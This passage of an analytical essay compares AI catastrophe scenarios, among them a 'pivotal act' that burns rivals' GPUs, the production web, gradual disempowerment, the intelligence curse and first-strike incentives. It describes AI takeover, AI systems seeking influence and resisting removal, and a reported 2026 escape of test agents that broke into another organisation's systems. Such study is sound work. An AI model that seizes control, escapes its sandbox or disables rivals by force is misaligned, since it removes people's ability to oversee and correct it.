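Two other changes matter more to who decides. In the story, the Chinese government has "woken up" by mid-2026 and begun merging the country's AI projects into one. The team now says this does not seem to have happened. DeepCent gets within two months of OpenBrain in the story, helped by that merger and by China's theft of an OpenBrain model. By one combined measure of ability, real Chinese models were about four months behind in mid-2026, and the team suspects the true gap was larger. A real committee with a longer lead would find it easier to vote for a delay, though a theft could quickly shrink the gap.

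The team also clarified that its dates now assume everyone goes as fast as is technically possible, so they no longer include any guess about whether people will decide to slow down. It had been unclear whether the earlier dates allowed for governments stepping in.

The group's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes what its members think should happen. The United States and China make a deal that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade. In this plan, two governments make the decisive choice, rather than a committee inside one company. Kokotajlo told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that AI companies should be transparent about nearly everything except the numbers that make up their trained models, so that outsiders can check their work.

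### The pivotal act

In the slowdown ending, the President can stop OpenBrain's American rivals by law. Yudkowsky had argued earlier, in *AGI Ruin* (2022), that if nobody could stop a developer's rivals that way, the developer would have to carry out a *pivotal act*, a single action that uses powerful AI to prevent anyone else from building a catastrophic system.

Yudkowsky argues that other developers will soon catch up with the leading one, because the chips needed for AI are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods. He guesses that two years after the leader becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do it too. If the leader holds back or builds only something weak and harmless, one of the others will go ahead. His recurring example is Facebook's AI laboratory, which "destroys the world" six months later. An agreement among all the big developers would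 only delay the catastrophe, because smaller ones would eventually catch up unless progress in chips and software stopped completely. He concludes that while only one or a few actors have AGI, one of them has to use it to stop everybody else.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with an AI system that builds microscopic machines to find and burn all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this, but uses it to indicate roughly how much power a pivotal act would need, and considers it only a mild overestimate. He thinks a system weak enough to be safe couldn't stop the rivals, because they have similar abilities and don't want to be stopped, and that a system strong enough to overcome them could also kill everyone if it were misaligned. He includes this argument in a list of reasons why he expects humanity to fail.

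He thinks catastrophe will come whichever developer holds back, because another will take its place, so by the replacement test the cause is structural. But he also thinks one developer could decide to disable the rest and so change the outcome completely. Both claims can be true, because a developer that only holds back leaves the others free to act, while a pivotal act stops them. It also matters little which developer performs the pivotal act, provided that its AI is aligned and it doesn't use its new power for something worse.

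Andrew Critch objects in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that planning such an act would affect everyone else before the act took place. The project would need staff willing to treat the rest of the world as opponents, and they might come to distrust one another. As employees left for other companies, rivals would learn of the plan. Those rivals would fear for their property and perhaps their lives, and hurry to finish their own systems. If the developer still finished first, it would feel pressure to act before anyone could stop it, even if it hadn't finished checking that its AI was safe. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch applies this argument to the GPU example, saying that other laboratories would become desperate to "get there first" with a pivotal act of their own.

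This matters for the one-actor test, which allows for everyone's reactions to the change. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe is 50% and that a developer has a 30% chance of carrying out a pivotal act that removes it. If nobody reacts to the plan, the risk falls to 35%. But if frightened rivals cut corners, raising the risk to 75% whenever the act fails or never happens, the overall risk is 0.7 × 75%, or about 53%. The plan then makes things worse, even though the act would have worked. It would break even if the rivals' reaction raised the risk to about 71% instead of 75%. These figures leave out the danger that the act itself goes wrong.

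Critch also argues that even if AGI is dangerous and someone else would eventually build an unsafe one, it doesn't follow that the first developer has to stop the others by force. Well before it has AGI, that developer could demonstrate alarming new abilities to influential outsiders, who could then help bring in regulation. Critch is willing for humanity to develop ways of disabling computer hardware in an emergency, for example if an AI system escapes onto the internet, but he doesn't want AI companies to be the ones planning to use them. He would rather humanity changed course through many acts by many people and institutions.

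A commenter objected that Critch's earlier post lists the difficulties of acting alone without showing that they are worse than the difficulty of getting every major government to act together. Critch answered that the act "can't come out of a vacuum", and that one has to count the fear and panic beforehand. The commenter is right that Critch gives no comparison. But Critch is right that the case for a pivotal act must also account for what happens before the machines are ready. To outsiders, a company preparing to disable every other developer's chips would look much like a company preparing to seize power. Its good intentions would be hard to prove, and other people would have reason to resist whether or not it had them.

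The plan also requires one developer to be well ahead of the rest, because a rival with a comparable system could defend itself or strike back. As more developers catch up, stopping them all with a single act becomes harder.

### Deliberate mass killing

Someone might also use AI to kill as many people as possible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats harmful human use as a separate route to catastrophe, partly because such use can begin with a system working exactly as its makers intended. Making the system obey its user does not help if the user intends the harm.

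In a single attack, the attacker's decision matters most. With many possible attackers, the arithmetic is the same as for the twenty developers. If a thousand people each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%, and stopping one person would lower it by less than 0.05 percentage points. The overall danger would therefore be structural, even though the attacker's decision would explain each attack.

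The number of possible attackers depends partly on earlier decisions by a few people. In *AI 2027*, a company called OpenBrain releases a model, and outside evaluators find that it could help amateurs make biological weapons. As long as the model runs only on OpenBrain's own computers, the company can refuse dangerous requests. The government in the story fears that terrorists with a copy might be able to destroy civilisation. One company's security can therefore keep the danger small, but only until somebody else releases an equally capable model.

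## The view that competition removes human control

Some researchers think people could lose control of the world even if nobody attempts a coup or terrorist attack and no AI system seeks power. In their scenarios, firms and governments hand one task after another to AI systems, because the systems do the work better or more cheaply and anyone who refuses falls behind. If one firm or government refused, it would make little difference.

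### Getting what you can measure

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, starts with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob find out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is harder, because there is no quick result to learn from.

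Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between how well we can achieve easily measured goals and how well we can achieve others. AI systems would get better at reducing reported crime than at preventing crime, and better at increasing people's wealth on paper than their actual control over resources. Institutions already favour targets that are easy to measure. As the systems improve, meeting these targets would become a worse guide to whether people are getting what they care about. A police force might lower complaints by hiding its failures and intimidating the people who complain. Investors might own ever more profitable companies while their advisers manipulate them into thinking their money is changing the world.

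For a while people would notice such problems and choose better targets. Eventually the systems would become too complex for that, and people would need AI to find the faults as well, and would again judge its work by something they can measure. Christiano doubts that there would be a moment when everyone agreed things had gone wrong. People would actually be getting richer at first, and looking prosperous is itself one of the easily measured goals. Some states might slow down, but they would quickly fall behind economically and militarily.

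Competition explains why the states that try to slow down fail, but it isn't the only cause in this story. Christiano describes what happens if researchers don't solve the problem of building aligned systems, so a developer who found a cheap solution might change the outcome, as in Carlsmith's account. The story may also sound gentler than it is. A commenter points out that by the end any effective army would consist of robots, so AI systems with the wrong goals could take what they wanted by force. Christiano's second scenario, in which systems that seek influence spread and then cause a sudden breakdown, is more openly violent.

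### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch makes competition the main cause of the catastrophe throughout. In the first version of the story, 1a, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language and planning, and several companies use it to build software that advises managers. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes replaces the chief executive.

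The most automated companies negotiate faster than the others and start trading with one another. These companies include suppliers of materials, builders, utilities and new manufacturers whose robots can make almost anything. Together they can soon operate without any outside company, and Critch calls this network the *production web*. One member develops software that can do engineering work, including improving the management software. Within a few years most of the companies have replaced all their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

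Banks run by people are too slow for these companies, which switch to digital currencies and so leave regulators without a paper trail. Customers get many cheap goods, which makes it hard to argue in court that the companies are doing harm. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them happy. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals threaten human survival, people depend on the companies too heavily to shut them down. The companies use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until no humans are left.

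Critch then changes who does what:

| | 1a | 1b | 1c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First jobs to go | Managers | Engineers | Managers |
| Later software | Does engineering | Makes management decisions | Does engineering |
| Banks | Too slow, so companies stop using them | Too slow, so companies stop using them | Some automate and keep the companies' business |
| Governments | Lose track of the companies | Lose track of the companies | Demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom |
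| Ending | Extinction | Extinction | Extinction |

This applies the replacement test. In 1c the banks and the governments do better than before, but countries with strict rules have to relax them or lose importance. Some citizens ask for a shutdown, but their governments find that it would mean civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

The versions all end the same way because in each one automated firms outcompete the rest. Critch describes this competitive pressure as a control loop, a process that corrects deviations the way a thermostat corrects a room's temperature. A company that keeps its human managers loses business to faster rivals, so the economy becomes more automated anyway, whichever jobs are automated first. Critch warns against treating the loop as an agent with its own aims.

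Such a selection pressure could work without anybody changing their mind. Suppose 100 companies start at the same size. Five are fully automated and grow by 12% a year, while the other 95 grow by 2%. After fifty years, the automated companies make up about 85% of the total. If one of the five had kept its human staff and grown by 2%, the automated share would be about 82%. A tax that cancelled the advantage of automation would have kept it at 5%. Competition here is the kind of cause Ross asks for, rather than just a name for what the companies do, because a government could change the tax separately and see how the companies responded.

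Critch wrote every version, so their agreement can't show that real events would follow the same path. Besides competition, the versions all have governments and banks that eventually fall behind. Critch says it doesn't matter how or when this happens, only that it does, but a sceptic would dispute that it would happen at all. Changing the actors doesn't test this assumption, because no version includes a government that keeps up.

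In another pair of Critch's stories, two hostile countries build systems to detect an attack. In one story the systems retaliate automatically, and in the other they alert people who have public instructions to retaliate with everything they have. A false alarm kills everyone in both stories, but in the second this happens only if the people obey. Someone who doubted the alarm could prevent the war, so replacing a machine with a person might matter.

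### Why institutions have served people

Nobody in Critch's story understands what the automated companies are really aiming at. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control even if each AI system did the task it was given. Gradual disempowerment is their name for a step-by-step loss of influence over the economy, culture and the state, without any seizure of power. They make six claims:

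1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human labour and thought.
3. If AI replaces human labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where institutions already reward things that are bad for people, AI systems will pursue those rewards more effectively.
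5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one makes trouble in the others worse.
6. If they all drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence events, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Kulveit and colleagues think we overlook how much institutions depend on people because we have never seen an institution that could do without them. The lack of an example also makes the claim hard to test.

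In the economy, firms and people depend on each other. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and for more than a century about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour. A café sells coffee because its customers have money, and most of them have money because they can do useful work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does the arithmetic, but somebody still has to know what to calculate. If AI can do the rest too, most people no longer get their money from wages, and their spending no longer steers what firms produce.

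Firms would have several reasons to replace workers with AI. They can copy an AI system for the price of the computers, while a human expert takes years to train. Payroll taxes and safety rules apply to employees but not to software. And when people expect AI to take over a job, fewer of them train for it, so firms need the AI sooner. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds an intermediate stage, in which people working with AI assistants replace people working without them. If the assistants distort what their users value, work could drift away from human values while people are still doing part of it.

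Kulveit and colleagues describe culture as an evolutionary process in which ideas and customs compete to spread. Harmful ideas have often spread widely, but an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. That limit weakens if AI systems can create and pass on ideas without people. Their early example is Sydney, a volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. People posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in another company's model. Sydney did little harm, and people made it famous, so it shows only part of what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

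Governments need taxpayers, officials, soldiers and police, and AI could replace all of these people without anybody attempting a coup. A government might automate its army because a rival is doing so, and its civil service because software is cheaper and can't be bribed. MacInnes and colleagues make the general point in a 2024 article, quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

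David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, applied this to elections in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. He expects competition to force any party that wins to take power away from the population, and he isn't especially afraid of one party staying in power. If 30% or 40% of people had no work and plenty of time to protest, he thinks the state would have to restrict them or collapse. He thinks it would also have lost its old reason to leave people free, which was that it needed them to work.

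### Comfortable or destitute

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative disempowerment*, people may live well, but their share of influence shrinks. In *absolute disempowerment*, they lose their basic security or freedom.

| | Relative | Absolute |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People are rich, but AI systems make most decisions and use most resources | People can't afford land, energy or other necessities |
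| Culture | Human art flourishes at the margins of a culture that AI systems mostly produce | AI systems spread ideas that people can't follow and that may harm them |
| State | People still vote, but AI systems draft and apply the laws | The state treats people as a nuisance or a security risk |

Although the outcome in the first column could look like success, Kulveit and colleagues count it as an enormous loss because humanity could no longer direct its resources toward its own ends. A reader who cares more about comfort than control might disagree.

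It is also unclear why the first condition would lead to the second. If the economy grew a thousandfold and people kept only 1% of it, they would have ten times today's total income. Duvenaud answers that growth eventually makes some basic resource scarce. Others in the economy might then see a family on an acre of land as wasting space and sunlight that could support millions of digital minds. He compares the family to the English aristocracy, who owned the land before the Industrial Revolution and mostly missed out on the new wealth. But he admitted to Wiblin that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people couldn't keep collecting a small share forever.

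Even so, some supporters of the view think the danger is very high. Duvenaud gives a 70–80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100. In 2024 Critch gave a 50% chance that people would gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, mostly through a process like the production web. These are personal judgments. Unlike Carlsmith, neither man derives his figure from separate estimates for each step.

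### Why one institution may not rescue another

Citizens who had lost their economic power could still try to use the state to protect themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why this might fail. One is that institutions can influence each other for harm as easily as for good. The tobacco industry used its money for decades to shape government policy and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing people could do the same, and the profits would give them more to spend.

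Fixing the problem in one area can also move it to another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone a basic income. People can buy things again, but they now depend on a state that no longer relies on their taxes. If it later cuts the payments, they can't put pressure on it by threatening to stop working. Similarly, regulating what AI systems say gives the government more power over what citizens read and believe.

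Finally, the same incentives would operate across society at the same time. Firms would replace employees while governments replaced officials and many people chose AI companions, so each institution would weaken just when the others needed its help. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, adds that governments may be too busy with visible crises to act, though the evidence is a simulation built on Sahoo's own assumptions.

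### The intelligence curse

Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that depends on taxes from AI to a *rentier state*, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) centres its argument on this comparison. Many countries rich in natural resources have poorer citizens and slower growth than countries with more varied economies, a pattern political scientists call the "resource curse". Drago and Laine think AI could have a similar effect on every country that relies on it.

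The argument starts from the reasons powerful organisations treat ordinary people well. People bring in money, through taxes or profits, and they can threaten an organisation's hold on power. A state builds schools because educated citizens produce more that it can tax. Technology companies have offered free meals and laundry to attract programmers they badly needed. If AI does the work, states and companies get no return on this spending.

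Drago and Laine expect large companies to stop hiring junior staff first and then to replace people layer by layer up to the executives. They admit that regulation, unions or sceptical managers could slow this down, and that the last stages are speculative. As wages disappeared, governments would get more of their money from AI companies. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country, a group of mostly rich economies. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia 75%. Drago and Laine suggest that the curse will be taking hold when other countries' figures start to look like those of Norway and Saudi Arabia.

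They also think the intelligence curse would be stronger than the resource curse. Oil states still need people to run their armies and offices, and they have a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out. A state with advanced AI and robots would have neither reason to invest in its people.

Oil states have turned out very differently from one another. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014 and had each been under one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think rulers spend according to the threats they see to their own survival. If they are right, the comparison makes the intelligence curse look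 worse, because an oil-rich ruler may share the money to prevent a revolt, but a ruler with a loyal robot army would have less need to.

Norway escaped the curse another way. It was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth over $300,000 per citizen. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, doubt that the political curse is general. They suggest it may exist only in certain periods, such as after the oil price rises of the 1970s, or in certain places. The United States and Canada grew rich partly on natural resources and stayed democratic, and oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela.

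These cases are evidence against the idea that resource money alone decides how a state treats its people. They don't rule out the weaker claim that it removes one reason to treat them well, which seems to be what Drago and Laine mean. When a reader on the forum LessWrong called the scenario in *The Intelligence Curse* implausible, one of the two authors replied that it described a force they expect to act in many different scenarios, rather than a single scenario. If the weaker claim is right, good institutions can still lead a state to treat its people well, as in Norway, provided that those institutions survive the change.

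### What the argument assumes

Competitive pressure has to be strong to determine the outcome regardless of who is in charge. In the example of the 100 companies, automation raised growth by ten percentage points. If it raised growth by only one point, the automated companies' share would grow from 5% to about 8% in fifty years, instead of to 85%, and people would have much longer to respond. The argument therefore requires that keeping people in charge put firms and states at a greater disadvantage than they can sustain, not just that AI be useful.

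Some historical evidence suggests that competition puts strong pressure on states. Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* examines two hundred years of data and finds that countries adopted new technology faster when power was less concentrated in a few states. It attributes this to fear of attack or coercion by other states. But adopting a technology isn't the same as giving up control to it, and the result also means that the pressure varies. A country far ahead of its rivals might feel little of it. Its leaders would then have a real choice, and the outcome would depend on them, as the agential account describes.

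For competition to remove human control, the pressure also has to reach nearly everyone with power. A firm without serious rivals can keep its human managers, and a slow court does not go out of business. Such exceptions protect human control only if they remain important. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the strongest economies may end up in the countries where people have the least influence. Dafoe argued in 2015 that people can ignore economic and military competition for a time, but that it still limits what happens on a large scale. The pressure must last, too. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that the gradual accounts all assume uninterrupted technological progress.

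The view also assumes that agreements to limit competition fail. In a scenario from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), world leaders recognise the danger and try to slow automation together, but any country that cheats gains a decisive economic advantage, while the economies of countries that comply shrink. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the others do, although all would be better off if nobody cheated. The scenario assumes that the other countries can't detect cheating in time or penalise it enough to deter it.

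Joint restraint might work even where restraint by one company or country fails. A company that stops alone loses customers to its rivals, which wouldn't happen if they all stopped. Critch illustrates this with the group walking to a restaurant, where it can be easier to persuade everyone to eat elsewhere than to keep one person from going along. Kulveit and colleagues are less hopeful about limits on AI, because a rule that sacrifices more wealth gives people more to gain by evading it. They expect such rules to serve mostly as stopgaps while people look for a better solution, and say that nobody has a plausible plan for one yet.

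## How the main scenarios divide

AI could also lead to catastrophe without a takeover, a coup or runaway automation. Smaller harms could weaken a society until an ordinary shock destroyed it. AI could make starting a nuclear war tempting, or a well-meaning company could gradually end up releasing something dangerous. All three scenarios end with an obvious decision, such as an attack or a launch, but the people who describe them usually look much earlier for the cause.

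### Damage that builds up

The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as a single event, "the decisive moment of human history". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, proposes an alternative, the *accumulative hypothesis*. In this scenario, many smaller harms from AI build up and worsen one another until society is so fragile that some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Researchers usually call these smaller harms ethical or social risks, and treat them as a separate subject from human extinction.

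Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a story set in 2040. AI-generated fakes have made sensible public debate almost impossible, and criminals hack into homes through smart refrigerators and mirrors. Governments watch everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. None of this causes a collapse by itself. Then a cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash and people riot, and years of disinformation have left them too distrustful to restore order together. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

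A person or group decided to launch the cyberattack that triggered the collapse, but in a society this fragile, something else would probably have triggered it before long. Suppose each year brings a 10% chance of a shock big enough to destroy the society. By the same arithmetic as for the twenty developers, the chance of collapse over twenty years is 88%. Preventing all such shocks for one year would lower it only to 86.5%, while repairing the society so that the yearly chance falls to 1% would lower it to 18%.

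*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 as a small precedent. Financial firms had spent years handing their trading over to fast algorithms. Then one very large sell order set off a chain of automated selling that wiped almost $1 trillion off American share prices in minutes. But prices rebounded within half an hour, which points to a weakness in the accumulative hypothesis, since fragility explains why damage spreads but not why it would be permanent.

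Kasirzadeh considers a similar objection, that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected. COVID-19 showed this when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection is a good reason to expect a crisis to spread but a weaker reason to expect no recovery, since most economies did recover from the pandemic, and connections also allow undamaged places to help damaged ones. The hypothesis is easier to defend in a milder version that Kasirzadeh allows for, in which the result is catastrophic but not existential.

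Kasirzadeh also responds to the complaint that nobody could track so many interacting problems, arguing that the complexity is a reason to build better monitoring, which could detect when a society was close to a critical threshold. But Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate where any threshold lies, so we can't yet tell how close we are to one.

### A reason to strike first

Zwetsloot and Dafoe worried that AI might reveal where a state hides its missiles and submarines. A simple model shows why this could be dangerous even if nobody wanted a war. In a crisis, a leader thinks there is a probability *q* that the rival is about to attack. Being struck first would mean a loss of *L*. Striking first would mean a loss of *F*, because some of the rival's weapons would survive and hit back. If peace brings no loss, the expected loss from waiting is *qL*, so striking first looks better whenever *q* is greater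 than *F*/*L*.

While both sides can hide their weapons, a first strike achieves very little, because the retaliation would be about as bad as being attacked first. *F*/*L* is then close to 1, and the leader would have to be almost certain that an attack was coming to justify striking. If AI made it possible to destroy most of the rival's weapons at once, *F* might fall to a fifth of *L*, and a suspicion of just over 20% would be enough to justify a strike. The rival's leaders can do the same calculation, so they would have more reason to fear an attack, and if they prepared for one, the first leader would become more suspicious.

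The model is crude and leaves out any moral reluctance to kill millions of people. Real leaders would also doubt whether the tracking worked. One surviving submarine can destroy many cities, so *F* might never fall that far. AI would have to be very reliable before a first strike looked safe, though a frightened leader might overestimate its reliability.

Individual decisions can matter a great deal in such a crisis. In September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false. A more obedient officer might have reported an attack. But Petrov could do nothing about the two countries' hostility or their missiles, so another false alarm could have put another officer in the same position. Chin similarly argues that once a race to develop AI has made relations between countries unstable, almost any event could start a war.

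A software company that refused to build the tracking system would probably change little, since a government could find another supplier, but a leader who refused to fire might prevent the war, unless the other side fired.

### Organisations that drift

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) compare AI developers with the organisations behind three famous disasters. The term "normalization of deviance" comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle *Challenger*. It means that an organisation repeatedly departs from a safety standard without anything bad happening, until its staff regard the departure as normal. This can happen even when nobody is reckless or cynical.

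On the night before *Challenger*'s launch in January 1986, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol warned that freezing weather could make the seals in the booster rockets fail. NASA went ahead, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts. Engineers had seen damage to the seals on earlier flights, but each safe return had made the next launch easier to approve. By 1986, the burden of proof had shifted from people who wanted to launch to those who wanted to wait.

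At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and part of the reactor core melted. Operators had got used to handling small faults without reporting them, so the people who could have acted on them never heard about them. Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, because their software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. Boeing had chosen to modify an old design, which was quicker and cheaper than creating a new one, after its rival Airbus announced the A320neo. Boeing employees did much of the safety certification on behalf of the American regulator, whose managers overruled some of its engineers.

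Barkett and colleagues identify four causes that these cases share to different degrees: pressure to produce, false confidence from past success, information that does not reach the people who need it, and regulators who become too close to the companies they regulate. They find all four at AI developers. Companies race one another and treat each uneventful release as evidence that the next will be safe. Safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide on releases, and companies write and enforce their own safety policies. There has already been at least one serious warning, in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was still evaluating escaped from their test environment and broke into another organisation's systems.

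The comparison makes drift plausible but can't show how common it is. Barkett and colleagues chose their cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that such cases show how drift works rather than how often it ends in disaster. An organisation that notices the problem in time rarely faces a public inquiry. They also admit that safety researchers' resignations and revised safety policies, which look like signs of drift, could equally come from companies that are learning. They suggest that future research could distinguish the two by examining what prompts policy changes. Changes in response to new safety information would suggest learning, while changes that follow what competitors do would suggest drift.

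If NASA's managers had postponed Challenger's launch, the seven astronauts would have lived. But the seals would still have been faulty, and other managers with the same schedule and the same run of safe returns might well have approved another cold launch. The disaster therefore has an agential explanation at the level of NASA, which could have redesigned the seals, and a more structural one at the level of most of the people who worked there.

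### Eleven scenarios compared

In the third column below, "large" means that the risk would fall a lot if the named actor behaved differently, and "small" means that it would fall only a little. Several entries are rough judgements about scenarios that leave important details open.

| Scenario | Last decision that could have changed the outcome | One-actor test | Replacement test |
|---|---|---|---|
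| Sudden takeover by one AI | Whether to build or deploy it | Large for the AI, and for a developer without rivals; small for a developer with many | Usually the same ending with another builder or another misaligned goal |
| Christiano, Part I: AI pursues what is easy to measure | Whether states jointly limit automation while people can still judge the results | Small, unless someone finds a cheap way to align AI | Same ending |
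| Christiano, Part II: influence-seeking AI spreads, then control breaks down | Whether to stop deploying such systems while people can still remove them | Small for any one firm or AI system | Same ending |
| Production web | Whether governments jointly restrain automated companies before people depend on them | Small | Same ending in all of Critch's versions |
| Gradual disempowerment | Whether states jointly protect people's influence while they still have some | Small | Same ending |
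| *AI 2027*, race ending | The committee's 6–4 vote | Large for the committee; uncertain for one member | Probably the same vote |
| AI-enabled coup | Whether the plotter goes ahead | Large if only one person could do it | Depends on how many people in that position would try |
| Deliberate mass killing | Whether the attacker goes ahead | Large with one possible attacker; small with thousands | Different ending with one possible attacker; same with thousands |
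| War made likelier by AI | Whether a leader strikes | Large for the leader; small for a supplier of the technology | Uncertain, since other leaders would feel the same pressure but might hold back |
| Accumulated damage, then collapse | Whether to repair institutions before the trigger | Small, including for whoever pulls the trigger | Same ending with a different trigger |
| Organisational accident | Whether managers release or launch | Large for the organisation; small for most individuals in it | Probably the same ending, unless the organisation itself changes |

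In many of these scenarios, structure explains why somebody gets into a position to cause a catastrophe, and a particular choice explains what happens next. Competition gives OpenBrain a reason to build Agent-4, and then ten people vote on whether to keep using it. Hostility between two states leads both to build weapons and trackers, and then a leader decides whether to fire. This is because many firms or states can take the early steps, so each is easy to replace, but far fewer can take the last one. By then, one company may be ahead of the others, or one leader may control the weapons.

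Suppose that twenty developers together have an 88% chance of producing an AI system that could take over, and that the committee in charge of it then has a 60% chance of making the wrong decision. The total risk is about 53%. If one developer withdraws, it falls to 52%. If instead the committee takes enough care to cut its chance of a wrong decision to 20%, the total falls to 18%. Someone who blames the race between developers and someone who blames the committee could both accept these figures, because they are talking about different stages.

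The committee has this much influence only if the decision arises once. If five projects reach the same point one after another, each with a 60% chance of a fatal mistake, the total risk is 99%, and one careful committee lowers it only to 98%.

Some scenarios don't follow the pattern. Gradual disempowerment has no clear last step that anyone could refuse. Kasirzadeh's story has an obvious last step, the cyberattack, but it hardly matters who carries it out. Yudkowsky and Soares's version of a sudden takeover doesn't need competition even at the beginning, since they expect a company without rivals to fail too.

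One actor's choice can also lower the risk of one scenario and raise the risk of another. An operator can't carry out a long plan with an AI system that won't follow instructions, so a deliberate catastrophe requires AI that is at least partly aligned, as *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues. A developer who made AI systems reliably obedient would make an AI takeover less likely but might make a coup easier. Anyone applying the one-actor test to the overall risk from AI has to add up both effects.

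### Why speed doesn't settle the question

Clarke and Martin published a different classification in 2021, comparing seven stories of AI takeover by how suddenly AI improves, whether one system takes over or many do, and how the systems came to have the wrong goals. It covers only takeovers by AI, so it leaves out coups, misuse and war. Its categories don't match the division between agential and structural causes neatly, although fast stories with a single AI may sound agential and slow ones with many AIs structural.

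A catastrophe that unfolds slowly can still be caused by a decision. For example, a single chief executive might decide to build a secret loyalty into an AI system, and that loyalty might take years to spread from one generation of systems to the next.

A fast catastrophe can also have a structural cause, as in Critch's "flash economy". After a breakthrough, several AI systems become superintelligent within months, and each takes over much of an industry. They divide the Earth and the space above it into sectors to avoid fighting one another. In the first year, many people receive free food and housing. By the second, everyone depends on the machines. The story ends as the production web does, but much sooner, and restraint by a single company would help just as little.

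In one of the slow stories, by Kokotajlo, many AI systems spread through the economy until one of them buys more computing hardware, improves faster than the rest and defeats all opposition. The story has a single winner but may still be structural, because another system might have pulled ahead if that one hadn't.

The speed of a takeover affects which assumptions a scenario needs. In a sudden takeover, people may need to make only one mistake, but the AI must be able to overpower the world starting with almost nothing. In a slow takeover, the AI can be weaker because people have already put it in charge of factories and drones. But anyone describing a slow takeover has to explain why people kept deploying such systems for years, perhaps after several small disasters, and they usually point to strong competition. Slow scenarios therefore tend to be more structural, though they don't have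 to be.

### Would Part I be permanent?

In Part I of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, AI systems keep getting better at meeting easily measured targets while people lose control of where society is going. This is an existential catastrophe only if the loss of control is permanent, and researchers disagree about whether that permanence requires AI systems that seek power.

Clarke has suggested five possibilities. Short-term incentives might prevent people from acting together, companies might capture their regulators, or it might be unclear whether anything was wrong. People might become dependent on AI and lose skills, or the AI systems might resist any attempt to take back control. A critic in an online discussion replied that only resistance would be enough. People already struggle with short-term incentives and unclear evidence, and the critic saw no reason for these problems to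 get much worse over hundreds of years. The critic also considered regulatory capture a problem with the companies' values rather than the AI's.

The critic added that a technology people depend on is hard to give up, but not necessarily hard to improve. Banning social media would be very difficult, yet YouTube changed its recommendation system, which had been designed to maximise clicks, to learn from users' feedback as well. On this view, Part I is a catastrophe only if the AI systems seek power, so it belongs with the other power-seeking scenarios.

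The YouTube example shows that people can alter a technology they depend on, but YouTube's owners wanted to change the system and could tell what was wrong with it. In Christiano's story, people eventually rely on AI to find the faults, so they may not know what to fix. And if Kulveit and colleagues are right that institutions will stop needing people, the leaders of those institutions may not want to fix the faults. The loss could then last a very long time without any AI system resisting. It would still be much easier to explain why nobody ever reversed the loss if AI systems sought power.

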